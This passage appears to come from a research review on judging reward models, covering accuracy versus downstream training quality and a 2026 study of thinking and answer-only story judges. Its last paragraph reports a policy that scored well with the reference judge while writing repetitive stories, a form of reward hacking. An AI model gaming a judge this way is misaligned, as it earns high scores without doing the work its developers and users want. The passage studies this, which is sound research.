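The contrast rests on only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of it. Without that model, the correlation for plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81, and the one for the stricter score falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The stricter score still does better on all three benchmarks, though by a smaller margin. However, developers need a test that detects reward models like RRM-32B, and plain accuracy failed to do so. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether each reason matched, so the stricter score partly measures agreement with that model.

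Overall accuracy counts every correct choice equally, but training depends on which features earn a high score. Checking the reasons for choices and splitting the AUROC by type of failure both address this weakness. Shang and colleagues addressed it by weighting ranking errors by the harm they do.

### The most accurate judge and the best teacher

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared "thinking" judges of short stories, which reasoned before giving a verdict, with "answer-only" judges, which did not. Both learned from the choices of a fixed reference judge with 32 billion parameters. The thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

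The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies and had the reference judge compare the results. In seven of eight matched settings, the less accurate answer-only judge produced the policy with the better peak performance. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the gap was entirely above zero.

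Accuracy also did not predict which version of a single judge would train the best policy. One thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. The length of policy training mattered as well. One policy trained with a trained thinking judge peaked at 803 Elo points but had dropped to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with a far less accurate off-the-shelf thinking judge had reached 542. The trained judge therefore looks better if the policies are compared at their peaks, but worse if they are compared at step 460.

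These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which is an answer-only model from the same family as the others, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that human readers lack. When a different, larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, about what chance would produce. A policy could also get high scores from the reference judge while writing repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.
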